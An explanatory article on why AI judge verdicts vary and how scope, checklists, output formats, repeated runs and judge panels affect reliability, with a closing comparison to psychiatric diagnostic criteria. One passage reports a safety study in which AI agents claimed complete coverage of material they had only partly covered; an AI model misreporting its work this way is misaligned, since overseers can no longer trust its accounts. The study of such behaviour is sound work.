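# Making AI judge verdicts reproducible with defined scope and checklists

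## What an AI judge is and how its task can be constrained

An AI judge is a language model that assesses a piece of work, such as an essay, a computer program or another model's answer, and returns a verdict. The verdict may be a pass or fail, a score, or a preference between two candidates. A model that lists defects instead is usually called an AI reviewer. AI judges became the standard way to grade open-ended text after the benchmark MT-Bench was released in 2023 (Ayyagari, 2026, *Pinned and Still Unstable*). Open-ended work has no answer key that a simple program could match, and human graders take time and money. But an AI judge can pass a piece of work on one run and fail it on the next, and a change of wording or model can also change the verdict. Developers therefore try to narrow the judge's task by limiting what it looks for, giving it fixed questions to answer, or prescribing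 the form of its answer.

*Rubrics Carry the Standard* (Asgari, Ying and colleagues, 2026) uses a short security report on an invented company with three cloud storage accounts as a test case. The first account holds a folder of payroll files that anyone on the internet can read, and no log records who reads them. The second still accepts shared keys, which work much like a master password, and nobody has replaced them in 400 days. The third has a folder of website files that is public on purpose. The report identifies the payroll exposure and the missing log, and correctly treats the website folder as harmless, but it omits the old keys.

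An AI judge now receives the report and the full inventory of the company's settings. It is told to answer "Pass" if this is a correct findings report for the environment, and otherwise "Fail". Suppose, hypothetically, that the first run returns a pass and the second a fail. Both verdicts are defensible, because every statement in the report is true but the report omits a real weakness, and the instruction doesn't specify whether a "correct" report must also be complete. A gold label is a verdict that evaluators take as correct, either by construction or from trusted human judgement. Here the gold label is fail, and the researchers can be sure of it because they wrote the weakness into the inventory themselves. Given only this instruction, the judges in the experiment tended to be lenient. Depending on the model, they passed 75% to 100% of similar reports that each omitted a planted finding.

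### Where AI judges are in use

Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes an index of nine tests for comparing language models. Some of the tests need no judge, because a program can run the submitted code or inspect the final state of a simulated office system. In a test on long PDF documents, a judge marks answers against 1,275 written criteria spread over 100 tasks, and an answer counts only if it meets every criterion for its task. In a test of hard academic questions, the judge only decides whether an answer is equivalent to the reference answer. For simulated office projects, the firm uses panels of three judges from different companies to reduce bias towards a judge's own model family. One judge from the panel decides each check, and that judge stays the same for every tested model so that the results are comparable.

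Software companies use AI reviewers to check proposed changes to programs. Anthropic's *Code Review* documents one such service. Several agents read a change in parallel, each looking for a different class of problem, and a further step checks their candidate findings against how the code actually behaves. The service posts the remaining findings as comments, each with a severity tag, but neither approves nor blocks the change. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* reports that the company runs the service on nearly all its own changes, and that the share of changes receiving substantive comments rose from 16% to 54%. That figure doesn't measure whether the comments were correct.

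Scientific conferences have begun to do something similar with papers. At AAAI-26, an AI conference, all 22,977 papers in full review received one clearly labelled AI review alongside the human ones. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes the system, which examined each paper in five stages (story, presentation, evaluations, correctness and significance) for less than a dollar per paper. Each review had a fixed structure of synopsis, strengths and weaknesses, with no score or recommendation. King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, call this the largest deployment to date, and in their own comparison AI reviews beat those of well-paid human experts on every measure they could construct. In a survey after the machine learning conference ICML 2026, 22.5% of the reviewers who were completely banned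 from using language models reported having used one anyway, according to Dudík (2026), in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*.

Judges also supply the reward in reinforcement learning, where a model produces answers, receives a score for each, and shifts towards whatever scored higher. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) gives the basic formula for rewards based on written criteria: score the answer on each criterion, multiply each score by that criterion's weight, and add up the results. A lenient or erratic judge does more harm in training than on a leaderboard, since the trained model learns from the judge's mistakes.

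Safety tests use AI judges to classify behaviour. For example, *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) examined whether AI agents exaggerate how much of a task they have done. A judge read 774 runs in which an agent had covered only part of its material, and sorted them by whether the agent admitted the gap, didn't mention it or claimed complete coverage. All eight repeated judgements agreed on 91.1% of the runs.

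### Forms of verdict

A judge could give its verdict on the storage report in several forms. The simplest is the free-form verdict of the opening case, in which the judge weighs everything at once and returns "Pass" or "Fail", with or without reasons. Another is a scale. Asgari and colleagues also had judges rate reports from 1 to 5 on groundedness, completeness and actionability. A scale gives more information than a single word, but somebody must still decide which score is good enough, and judges differ in how readily they give top marks.

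In a pairwise comparison, the judge sees two reports and names the better one or declares a tie. *RealMath-Eval* (2026), a benchmark of judges that grade human mathematical reasoning, contrasts pairwise ranking, which is central to collecting preferences, with applications such as educational grading, which need a score for a single item that means the same thing each time. A preference cannot show that both candidates are inadequate. For example, if two storage reports both omit the old keys, the judge can still name one of them as better.

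A checklist breaks the assessment into separate yes-or-no questions, or checks. It needs a scoring rule to turn the answers into one verdict, commonly that every check must pass. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) places forms of assessment on a line from holistic (one overall judgement) through analytic (a score for each of several dimensions) to atomic, where the evaluator answers "whether" rather than "how much". It mostly reserves the word "rubric" for the last two. Usage varies, and it is simpler to call any written grading standard a rubric and treat a checklist as one type.

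A judge can be given a reference answer with any of the verdict forms above. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) instead lists scoring against a reference answer as a third format, beside single scores and pairwise comparison. In the storage case, the inventory is the reference.

### Scope, checklist and output format

Scope is the set of defect types the judge should look for and those it should ignore. A checklist sets the questions it must answer, and the output format sets the form of the answer. Anthropic's documentation contains an example instruction file for a code reviewer that uses all three. The file limits scope under the heading "Do not report", which excludes formatting errors that automatic tools already catch. Its checklist, under "Always check", includes requirements such as a test for every new entry point to the service. An output rule caps minor comments at five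 per review, with any others reduced to a count in the summary.

The "Always check" list is not quite a checklist, because the reviewer must look at each item but does not have to record a yes or no for each. If the reviewer does not mention the tests, a reader cannot tell whether it found them or never looked.

*Can LLMs Catch a Rigged Backtest?* (Ulesov, Smirnov and colleagues, 2026) isolates the effect of scope on an AI judge. A backtest runs a trading strategy on past market data to see how it would have performed, and a careless or dishonest programmer can rig it, for instance by letting the strategy use future prices. The paper pairs each of 48 flawed backtests, written for the experiment, with a sound version that differs in one detail of method. The same model audited the same code with and without a list of eight types of flaw. Without the list, it caught 35 of the 48 flawed programs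 and wrongly flagged 45 of the 48 sound ones. With the list, it caught all 48 and wrongly flagged 10. The list also supplied the labels that the scoring program expected, which may explain some of the gain in catches but would not explain the drop in false accusations.

The checklist can change while the scope stays fixed at "weaknesses in the inventory that the report omits" and the answer stays yes or no. The judge could answer one question about whether the report mentions every weakness, or separate questions about the payroll folder, the missing log and the shared keys. It looks for the same weaknesses either way, but separate questions require it to give an answer about each one.

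In practice, the content of a checklist often changes the scope as well, because a judge that only answers fixed questions effectively has no scope beyond them. For the storage company, Asgari and colleagues first wrote six checks that covered the payroll folder, the log and several kinds of false claim. The judge answered yes to all six for the report that omits the keys, so the report passed. A later version of the checklist included a question about any other weakness in the inventory. The judge answered no to that question alone, so the report failed under the every-check rule. The judge, the report, the answer format and the scoring rule were the same both times.

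A judge's output format can be changed without changing its task. In an early version of Ayyagari's study of judges that compare two answers, the judge wrote its preference for A, B or a tie in ordinary text, and a program then searched the text for the verdict. The program could not read about 24% of the replies from one judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro. Ayyagari then enforced a reply field that accepts only A, B or a tie. The judge still made the same kind of comparison, but there was far less room for error in recording its verdict.

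Changing the format can change the scoring rule too. Asgari and colleagues also joined their checks into a single paragraph and asked for one overall pass or fail. The requirements were the same, but the judge now weighed them together, whereas before a fixed rule had combined its separate answers.

### Measuring errors and agreement

Two rates describe a judge's errors against gold labels. Recall is the share of flawed items, or of real defects, that the judge catches. The false-positive rate is the share of sound items that it flags or fails. In the backtest experiment, the judge without the list had a recall of 35/48 (72.9%) and a false-positive rate of 45/48 (93.8%). The two rates need to be read together, because a judge that fails everything has perfect recall.

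The terms reliability and validity come from psychological and educational measurement. Reliability is how far repeated or parallel judgements of the same thing agree, and validity is how far a judgement measures what it is meant to measure. If two runs reach different verdicts on the storage report, at least one is wrong, so poor reliability limits validity. Good reliability does not guarantee validity, since a judge that passes every report is perfectly reliable but catches no omissions.

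Something close to this extreme occurs in practice. *Into the Unknown* (2026), a benchmark of AI agents on open research problems, ran each of two judges four times on every submission. GPT-6 Astra gave the same overall grade in all four runs for 86.5% of submissions, compared with 57.7% for Claude Opus 5.5. GPT-6 Astra's runs also always agreed on whether a submission had cleared both of the first two grading hurdles, partly because it never judged that one had. Agreement among the runs doesn't show whether those verdicts were right.

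Raw agreement can mislead for a second reason. When defects are rare, two judges agree most of the time merely by passing nearly everything. Cohen's kappa, a statistic that the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for this. Suppose that two judges read the same 100 items, each flags 10, and they have 5 flagged items in common:

| | Judge B flags | Judge B passes | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
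| **Judge A flags** | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| **Judge A passes** | 5 | 85 | 90 |
| **Total** | 10 | 90 | 100 |

They agree on 5 + 85 = 90 items, so raw agreement is 90%. If each had flagged its 10 items at random, both would flag a given item with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 and both would pass it with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. Chance agreement is therefore 82%. Kappa is the agreement beyond chance, divided by the most that was available beyond chance:

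kappa = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.08 / 0.18 ≈ 0.44

A kappa of 1 means complete agreement, and 0 means no more than chance would produce. The value of 0.44 fits the table, where the judges agreed on only 5 of the 15 items that at least one of them flagged. Had each judge flagged 50 items, with 45 in common, raw agreement would again be 90%, but chance agreement would be 50% and kappa 0.80. Because kappa depends on how common the flags are, comparing it across different sets of work requires care. Ayyagari also objects to using kappa for leaderboards, because an average over all items mixes the close calls, where verdicts flip and rankings are decided, with easy cases on which any judge would be stable. Kappa also makes no use of gold labels, so two judges that wrongly flag the same ten items still score 1.

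A constraint on a judge can therefore succeed in one respect and fail in another, so outcomes such as consistency and coverage need separate attention. Consistency is whether the verdict stays the same when the judge runs again or another judge replaces it. Coverage is the range of defect types a review can detect. A judge can have high recall on a test set that contains only the defects it is good at finding and still have narrow coverage. When Biswas and colleagues surveyed the AAAI-26 reviewers and chairs, 49.4% of respondents agreed that the AI review had overlooked points a human would probably have caught, and 46.6% agreed that it had raised concerns a human would have had difficulty finding.

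The third outcome is false findings, which are reported defects that are not defects. In the backtest study, one audit reported that a sound program had unrealistic trading costs and cited the line that set a realistic cost. Because that line existed, this was not a hallucinated finding, a narrower category for findings that rest on evidence absent from the work. If a judge were told to look only for false statements, it would probably pass the storage report on almost every run and make no false findings, but the company would not learn about the problem with its keys.

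## How much AI verdicts vary and where the variation comes from

If the storage report passes on Monday and fails on Friday, the cause may be chance, a reworded instruction, a different judge model or a new version of the same one. In a pairwise comparison, it may also be the order of the two reports. The cause matters because a majority vote over several runs reduces the effect of chance but doesn't help if Friday's judge is stricter than Monday's.

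### Why a fixed judge can still change its verdict

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it scores every possible next token, and a setting called temperature controls how the program chooses among them. At a temperature of 1, the program draws at random according to the model's probabilities, so two runs often differ. At a temperature of 0, it always takes the highest-scoring token, so the same model should give the same output for the same input. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) lists AI judging among the practices that rely on this repeatability.

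In practice the scores themselves can differ slightly between runs, because computers round their results and so the order of an addition can change its total. With three significant digits, for example, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101.

*LLM-42* (2026) explains why a language model can add the same numbers in a different order from one run to the next. A server processes requests from many users together in a batch, and the size of the batch depends on who else is using the service. The graphics processor splits up its additions differently for different batch sizes, which causes small rounding errors that spread through the model's layers. These errors usually don't affect the output, but when two tokens have almost equal scores, they can change which one scores higher, and everything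 the model writes afterwards follows from a different token. A judge that explains its reasoning before giving a verdict generates more tokens, so there are more points at which the errors can change the text leading up to the verdict.

Rounding only partly explains the variation, since processing the same batch in the same way can give exactly the same result each time. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) reports an argument from the company Thinking Machines Lab that the usual cause is a lack of batch invariance, which means that a request's output depends on the other requests in its batch. Engineers can restore batch invariance, and according to *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026), some model-serving software has begun to do so. The type and number of processors and the precision of the arithmetic can also change the output. Customers of commercial services usually can't control any of these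 factors.

Ayyagari adds another possible cause. Some models send each token through only a few of their many sub-networks, and the choice of sub-networks can depend on other users' requests. Ayyagari could only send requests to a commercial platform and count the verdicts, so the study doesn't isolate any of these mechanisms and treats them all as hypotheses for the variation it measured.

### Repeated runs of the same judge

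Ayyagari measured how much verdicts still vary with the two standard precautions in place, a fixed model version and a temperature of zero. Four judges assessed answers from ten models on three benchmarks and repeated every judgement ten times. On Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2, the judge compared each answer with a fixed reference answer, and on MT-Bench it scored each answer from 1 to 10. The answers stayed the same throughout, so any variation between repeats came from the judge.

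Ten runs make 45 pairs. An item's flip rate is the share of those pairs in which the two verdicts differ, and the table gives the average over all items. For MT-Bench, a flip means a change in which of two models scored higher, or in whether they tied.

| Judge | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval 2 | MT-Bench, first turn |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (main judge) | 4.94% | 5.29% | 5.39% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.13% | 0.24% | 0.74% |
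| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.16% | 9.71% | 12.15% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.57% | not completed | 14.71% |

On the two pairwise benchmarks, flip rates range from 0.13% to nearly 10%. On Arena-Hard, Gemini gave the same verdict in all ten runs for 87.5% of the comparisons. On the other 12.5%, two runs disagreed about 40% of the time, which gives the overall flip rate of about 4.9% (0.125 × 0.396 ≈ 0.049). The other judges had similar flip rates on the items where their verdicts varied, so the judges differed mainly in how many such items they had. The 40% figure partly reflects how Ayyagari selected the items, since the calculation includes only those where at least one run differed from the rest, and a single differing run out of ten already gives a flip rate of 20%.

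Two details of the design limit the comparison between judges. Ayyagari did not prevent the platform from returning stored answers to repeated requests, which would make a judge look steadier than it is. The rates are therefore lower bounds, and some of Haiku's steadiness might come from stored answers. Gemini ran with the smallest reasoning allowance the platform accepts, and a larger one could have made it either more or less stable.

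The rankings of the ten models were much more stable than the individual verdicts, because chance differences mostly cancel over hundreds of comparisons. With Gemini as the judge, the top one, top three and top five models were the same in every run. Sonnet 4.5, a noisier judge, gave a different top three in at least 51% of pairs of runs, but no judge's runs ever disagreed on whether a model beat the reference overall. For models close together in the rankings, the limited number of test questions caused more uncertainty than the judge did. This is reassuring for someone ranking models, but much less so for the storage company, which needs one verdict on one report.

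Two smaller studies found more variation, under different conditions. In *Rating Roulette*, Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) ran three open-weight judges three times each with random sampling. They measured agreement between the runs with Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance as kappa does but can handle more than two sets of ratings. When the judges decided whether a summary was consistent with its source, alpha was 0.33 for Llama 3.1, 0.63 for a version of DeepSeek-R1 and 0.79 for Qwen 3. When they compared conversations from MT-Bench, the values fell to 0.27, 0.51 and 0.56. Even Qwen 3 gave the same verdict in all three runs on only 61.3% of the conversations.

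In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two OpenAI judges, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, compare the same two answers 50 times for each of 29 tasks, at a temperature of 1. On average, 13.6% of the runs went against the judge's own majority verdict, so the paper reports 86% consistency within a judge. Yagubyan calls the 13.6% a flip rate, but it measures something different from Ayyagari's. Counted over pairs of runs, it would be between 14% and 24%. The answers were deliberately close in quality, and their order changed at random between runs, so the figure partly reflects the effect of order.

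Tasks varied widely around the average. About three in ten produced the same verdict in all 50 runs, while on one task 56% of runs disagreed with the most common verdict (possible because the judges could also declare a tie). Lowering the temperature to zero cut the disagreement rate from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini, but only from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. Yagubyan attributes the remaining variation to the service's computation. The order of the answers may explain part of it if that order still varied in the test, as the description suggests.

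A temperature of zero is therefore worth using for consistency, but it may make verdicts slightly less accurate. Haldar and Hockenmaier found that their judges' agreement with human labels fell by 0.2 to 0.7 percentage points when they switched sampling off. That drop is no larger than the usual spread between single runs, so I would not put much weight on it. Taking the majority of three sampled runs had a clearer effect, raising accuracy by 1.2 to 2.5 points over a single run.

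### Wording and order

*Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) points out that anyone who deploys a judge commits to one phrasing of the instruction, and that repeated runs measure only how much verdicts vary under that phrasing. Measuring the effect of wording requires testing several versions of the instruction with the same work and criteria.

Yagubyan ran a small test of whether rewording a judge's instructions changes its verdicts, using two instructions meant to be equivalent, ten tasks and 20 runs for each combination. The majority verdict changed in 5 of 20 cases, which probably overstates the effect of wording alone. Some tasks were near ties, where two sets of 20 runs could produce different majorities even under the same instruction, and the second instruction also told the judge to work step by step.

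The effect of answer order is easier to test, because the evaluator can swap the two answers. In a pilot with 80 questions, Ayyagari found that Haiku's flip rate was 2.86% in one order and 2.89% in the other, and the same model won overall both ways. Order did not explain the instability between runs in the pilot, but one of the two models was clearly stronger, and a preference for the first or second position would matter more in a near tie. The main experiment always showed the reference answer first, so a judge that favours the first answer would do so in every run, which would shift the results without adding to the flip rate.

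Yagubyan reports a majority for answer A on 21 of 29 tasks with GPT-4o-mini as judge, and interprets this as a preference for whichever answer comes first. But Yagubyan also notes that GPT-4o-mini had written one answer in every pair, so the judge may have favoured its own answer.

### Different judge models

Yagubyan's two judges reached the same majority verdict on 22 of the 29 tasks (76%, kappa 0.51). This is lower than the 86% agreement within a single judge, even though each majority rests on 50 runs. With that many runs, chance can explain a disagreement between the judges only on the closest tasks. In three cases GPT-4.1-mini declared a tie where GPT-4o-mini chose a winner, which suggests that the two models have different thresholds for choosing a winner.

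*MÖVE* (Dalerci, Michael and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, compared variation between runs of one judge with variation between judges on the same scale. One judge scored the same outputs ten times, and three judges from different companies scored a common set. The typical spread between judges was two to four times the spread between runs of one judge. Much of the difference between judges was systematic. When they scored whether an answer was faithful to its source text, GPT-4o mini gave the lowest score on 90% of the samples. It accepted a causal claim only if the source stated the link explicitly, while Llama 3.3 70B also accepted a reasonable inference. The two judges were applying different definitions of "faithful", much as two readers of the storage report could apply different definitions of "correct".

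Ayyagari's verdicts also varied more between judges than between repeated runs of the main judge. On Arena-Hard, Gemini and the two Sonnet judges ranked 18% to 29% of model pairs in opposite orders, although the 29% figure is statistically uncertain and a length limit had cut some answers short. Ayyagari also listed 15 orderings expected from model generations, company product tiers and public leaderboards. Twelve held in all ten of Gemini's runs, but only eight in every run of every judge. On MT-Bench, the average score for the same answers ranged from 7.64 with Sonnet 4.6 to 9.58 with Gemini.

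### Dividing the variation among its sources

Generalizability theory, which the psychologist Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in a 1972 book, is a way to measure several sources of variation at once. Kishore (2026), in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, explains how to apply it to language models. If several judges each score the same essays more than once, every score can be written as a sum:

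score = overall mean + essay + judge + judge-by-essay + run

The essay term is how far the essay's average score across judges lies from the overall mean. The judge term is the judge's severity, or how far its scores lie above or below other judges' on average. The judge-by-essay term covers a judge's particular response to one essay, such as scoring it unusually low for its style. The run term covers whatever still changes when the same judge scores the same essay again. Because every judge scores every essay, an analyst can estimate the variance of each term separately and can add terms for the wording of the instruction.

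The theory then summarises how far the scores reflect the essays:

coefficient = essay variance / (essay variance + error variance)

What counts as error depends on how the scores are used. If one judge's scores are used only to rank essays, the judge's severity can be left out of the error variance because it shifts every score by the same amount. This gives the generalizability coefficient. Pass-or-fail verdicts also depend on the level of the scores, so they need the stricter dependability coefficient, which includes severity in the error variance.

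Kishore's worked example uses simulated ratings, so its numbers only illustrate the method. Repeated runs of one model with one instruction agreed closely, with an alpha of about 0.93. But when other acceptable models and instructions were counted as possible sources of error, a single rating had a generalizability coefficient of 0.74 and a dependability coefficient of 0.67.

Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, provides real data. Twelve models each scored 977 practice essays for Brazil's national school-leaving exam three times, on a scale from 0 to 1000 and at a temperature of 0.7. The variance of the scores divided as follows:

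| Source of variation | Share of variance |
|---|---:|
| Essay | 56.7% |
| Essay topic | 3.5% |
| Judge severity | 16.7% |
| Judge-by-topic | 1.0% |
| Judge-by-essay | 14.3% |
| Repeated runs | 7.8% |

Repeated runs account for less than a twelfth of the variance, and differences in the judges' severity account for about twice as much. The most lenient judge scored the essays 30 points above the human reference on average, and the harshest 189 points below it, a range of 219 points. Sunkavalli also tested eleven of the judges on four sets of English essays that two trained people had scored. The two people's averages differed by about 1% of the scale or less, while the judges' averages spanned 15% to 33%. The judges still varied 8 to 15 times as much as the people after a correction for their larger number, which tends to widen the range.

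If essay and topic differences both count as signal, these shares imply a dependability coefficient of 0.60 for one run of one judge drawn from the twelve. The generalizability coefficient, which leaves out severity, is 0.72. The shares would change with other essays or judges, but two other studies also found large differences between models. In *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026), seven models scored the same texts, and 33.4% of the variance came from constant differences between models and 32.2% from variation specific to a model and text. For its default set-up, which uses a single judge, *CyclicJudge* (2026) attributes over 94% of the variance in benchmark scores to constant differences between judges. The share is so high because a benchmark averages over many questions, which shrinks the effect of differences between questions but not the effect of a judge's severity, since severity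 affects every question.

Sunkavalli also tested paraphrased instructions. The judges' order from lenient to harsh stayed nearly the same in Portuguese (a rank correlation of 0.89, where 1 means an identical order) but changed more in English (0.56). A correction for a judge's severity may therefore stop working when somebody rewrites the instruction.

### New versions of the same model

Sunkavalli's panel included five pairs of older and newer models from the same company. All five differed in severity by more than chance would explain:

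| Change of model | Change in average score (0–1000) |
|---|---:|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 |
| Amazon Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |

The direction of the shift varied even within one family, with Sonnet becoming more lenient and then much harsher. A school that moved from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 between two year groups would see a drop of 133 points even if the students' writing had not changed. Agreement with human scores also changed in four of the five pairs. Before collecting the data, Sunkavalli had predicted that agreement would stay the same, which would have made such shifts hard to notice.

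All these models ran on one commercial platform, so a shift could come from the model itself or from the software that serves it. Researchers also can't always keep using an old version. The provider withdrew Sonnet 4 from Sunkavalli's account partway through the study, before the model had scored the English essays.

One safeguard is to have both versions score the same small set of essays. In Sunkavalli's simulations, 20 essays were enough to detect four of the five shifts at least 86% of the time, but detecting the 19-point change in Opus took about 100. Using a fixed version helps but is not sufficient. In Ayyagari's comparison of Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6, changing the version reversed the order of about 5 of the 45 pairs of models in the Arena-Hard ranking, but each version's verdicts also varied between runs.

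### What repeating the judge can and cannot fix

The effect of repetition on chance is simple to calculate. Suppose that a judge passes a close item 80% of the time, and that its runs are independent. Two runs disagree if the first passes and the second fails, or the reverse:

0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32

Now let the judge run five times and take the majority verdict. The majority is a pass if three, four or five runs pass, which has a probability of 0.205 + 0.410 + 0.328 ≈ 0.942. Two such majorities therefore disagree with probability 2 × 0.942 × 0.058 ≈ 0.11. Five times the computation has cut the disagreement from 32% to 11%. The benefit depends heavily on how close the item is:

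| Chance that one run passes the item | Two single runs disagree | Two majorities of 5 disagree | Two majorities of 11 disagree |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 95% | 9.5% | 0.2% | under 0.1% |
| 80% | 32% | 11% | 2% |
| 55% | 49.5% | 48% | 46% |

Majority voting over repeated runs works well when the judge clearly favors one verdict, but barely helps when its verdicts are split almost evenly. In Yagubyan's data, a majority of 11 runs matched the judge's 50-run majority 95% of the time on average. Three runs were enough for the more stable tasks, but even 50 did not reach that level for the less stable ones. An evaluator with a limited budget could run every item a few times, then either use the remaining runs on items with split votes or report those items as undecided.

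A majority vote also makes errors more consistent when a judge is usually wrong. The storage report that omits the old keys should fail, but a single run of the 80% judge passes it 80% of the time, and a majority of five runs passes it 94% of the time.

The same problem affects scores. The average of several runs by one judge can be written as:

average score = deserved score + judge's severity + judge-by-essay effect + average run error

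Averaging more runs brings the last term closer to zero, but the two terms before it are the same in every run. Suppose an essay deserves 650 points, the pass mark is 600, and the judge is the harshest in Sunkavalli's study, at 189 points below the human reference. Leaving aside the judge's particular reaction to this essay, its scores will scatter around 461. The average of a hundred runs would be very close to 461, and the essay would still fail. Lowering the temperature doesn't help either. For the eleven judges Sunkavalli tested at temperatures of both 0 and 0.7, average severity differed by no more than 9 points between the two.

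Using several judges improves dependability more than rerunning one judge. With the variance shares from the essay study, five runs of one judge would raise the dependability coefficient only from 0.60 to 0.64, and unlimited runs would raise it to 0.65. One run from each of five judges would raise it to 0.88. But a panel only averages out the differences between its members, so it doesn't remove harshness they share. Eleven of the twelve judges were harsher than the human reference, and the average of all twelve was about 88 points below it.

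Correcting that shared error requires some outside standard. Sunkavalli tested such a correction with Nova Lite as the judge and a pass mark of 600. Without correction, the judge failed essays that the human reference passed in 56% of all cases. Estimating the judge's average error from 100 human-scored essays and adjusting its scores cut this to 10%. However, the judge now passed another 16% of the essays that the human reference failed, so about a quarter of the verdicts were still wrong. The adjustment corrected the judge's average severity but not its disagreements with the human scores about particular essays.

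## What structured interviews and diagnostic criteria did for human judges

Human experts also disagree about the same case. Since the mid-twentieth century, psychiatrists and employers have tried to reduce that disagreement by writing down criteria and standardizing the questions, much as developers now do with AI judges. Their studies give some idea of how much this helps, although part of the gain depends on circumstances that an AI judge doesn't share.

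### Why psychiatrists disagreed

The American Psychiatric Association published its first *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders* (DSM) in 1952. The manual gave clinicians a common list of diagnoses, but its descriptions were so brief that psychiatrists had to decide for themselves where one disorder ended and another began. In *Reliability of Psychiatric Diagnoses* (Beck and colleagues, 1962), pairs of psychiatrists independently examined 153 patients and agreed on the specific diagnosis in 54% of cases. *The Reliability of Psychiatric Diagnosis Revisited* (Aboraya, Rankin and colleagues, 2006) lists similar results from the same period: 57% in a study with ten experienced psychiatrists, 63% for 90 outpatients, and about half for 426 state hospital patients.

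These figures make some of the disagreements look larger than they were. When both of Beck's psychiatrists said they were certain, they agreed in 81% of cases. When each named an alternative diagnosis as well as a preferred one, they shared at least one diagnosis in 82% of cases. Their ratings of how depressed each patient was, on a four-point scale, were within one point of each other 99% of the time.

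The last two results come partly from easier tests. Two psychiatrists who each name two diagnoses have more chances to match, and even two random ratings, spread evenly over a four-point scale, would fall within one point of each other 10 times out of 16. The 81% is more informative because it means that much of the disagreement was about patients at least one psychiatrist was already unsure about. Similarly, most of the flipped verdicts in Ayyagari's study came from a small group of comparisons.

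Ward and colleagues had an experienced psychiatrist interview a patient and a second psychiatrist interview the same patient after a few minutes' rest. The two psychiatrists then met to work out why their diagnoses differed. According to Aboraya and colleagues, the pairs attributed 62.5% of the disagreements to inadequate diagnostic categories, 32.5% to inconsistency in the clinician and 5% to inconsistency in the patient.

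These percentages reflect two problems. The first is unclear criteria. Two psychiatrists may hear the same symptoms and draw the line between two disorders in different places because the manual doesn't say where it lies. The second is unequal information. One psychiatrist may ask about nightmares while the other does not, or the patient may mention them in only one interview, and the two could then disagree even if they applied identical criteria. Most of the disagreements in Ward's study came from unclear criteria. Patients contributed to the unequal information, and clinicians could contribute to either problem through what they asked or how they interpreted the answers.

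Ward's percentages are imprecise because they rest on the psychiatrists' own explanations, and psychiatrists would find it more comfortable to blame the manual than their own interviews. Patients also had little time to change during the short rest between interviews. In ordinary practice, where the gap may be weeks, unequal information probably matters more. Aboraya and colleagues describe a patient who reports depression on one visit and flashbacks of past abuse on another. A clinician who pursues only the most pressing complaint might diagnose major depression the first time and post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) the second.

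### Written criteria and the DSM-III

Psychiatrists dealt with the unclear criteria first. A group at Washington University in St. Louis wrote explicit criteria for 15 conditions. Robert Spitzer and others expanded these to cover 25 categories for research. They then developed them into the third edition of the manual, the DSM-III, in 1980.

The criteria work like a checklist with a scoring rule. For example, a diagnosis of a major depressive episode requires two weeks of depressed mood or loss of interest, plus four other symptoms from a list that includes poor sleep, fatigue and poor concentration. Two psychiatrists who hear about the same symptoms no longer have to decide for themselves how many are enough, but the criteria can't help when one psychiatrist asks about sleep and the other doesn't.

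In *DSM-III field trials* (1979), Spitzer, Forman and Nee tested a draft of the manual on 281 adult patients. Two clinicians recorded separate diagnoses for each patient, after either a joint interview or separate ones. For the main group of mental disorders, kappa was 0.78 after joint interviews and 0.66 after separate ones. For personality disorders and specific developmental disorders, which the manual listed separately, it was 0.61 and 0.54.

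Agreement under the two earlier editions had usually been only fair or poor, so this looked like a large improvement. But the trial had no comparison group using the old manual. Spitzer and colleagues gave several possible reasons for the higher agreement, including the criteria, changes to the list of disorders, and more systematic descriptions. The samples were also small. According to a later reply by the team behind the DSM-5, only three diagnostic groups had 25 or more cases, and four perfect kappas of 1.00 were based on three cases or fewer. The clinicians chose which patients to include, which could have raised agreement if they preferred clear cases.

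### Depression in the DSM-5 trials

The organisers of the trials for the fifth edition, the DSM-5, took more care over these points. *DSM-5 Field Trials in the United States and Canada, Part II* (Regier, Narrow and colleagues, 2013) reports results from eleven academic centres. The organisers randomly assigned each patient to two clinicians, who held separate interviews between four hours and two weeks apart, without knowing any earlier diagnosis. Clinicians interviewed in their usual way, without a fixed list of questions, and afterwards filled in a computerised checklist of the criteria that supported their diagnosis. The checklist could make them apply the criteria more carefully, but it came too late to ensure that both had asked about the same symptoms.

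Of the 23 diagnoses with enough patients for a precise estimate, 14 had a kappa of 0.40 or more. Major depression, one of the most common, reached only 0.28 in adults, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.20 to 0.35. Its criteria had not changed since the previous edition. The results by centre, with PTSD for comparison, were:

| Centre | Major depression | PTSD |
|---|---:|---:|
| Dallas | 0.27 | 0.63 |
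| Houston | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| Los Angeles (UCLA) | 0.42 | – |
| San Antonio | 0.13 | – |
| **Pooled** | **0.28** | **0.67** |

To see what these values mean for a patient, suppose each clinician diagnoses a disorder in 30% of patients. If the first clinician makes the diagnosis, the probability that the second does too is 0.30 + kappa × 0.70. That is about 50% for major depression and about 77% for PTSD, compared with 30% by chance.

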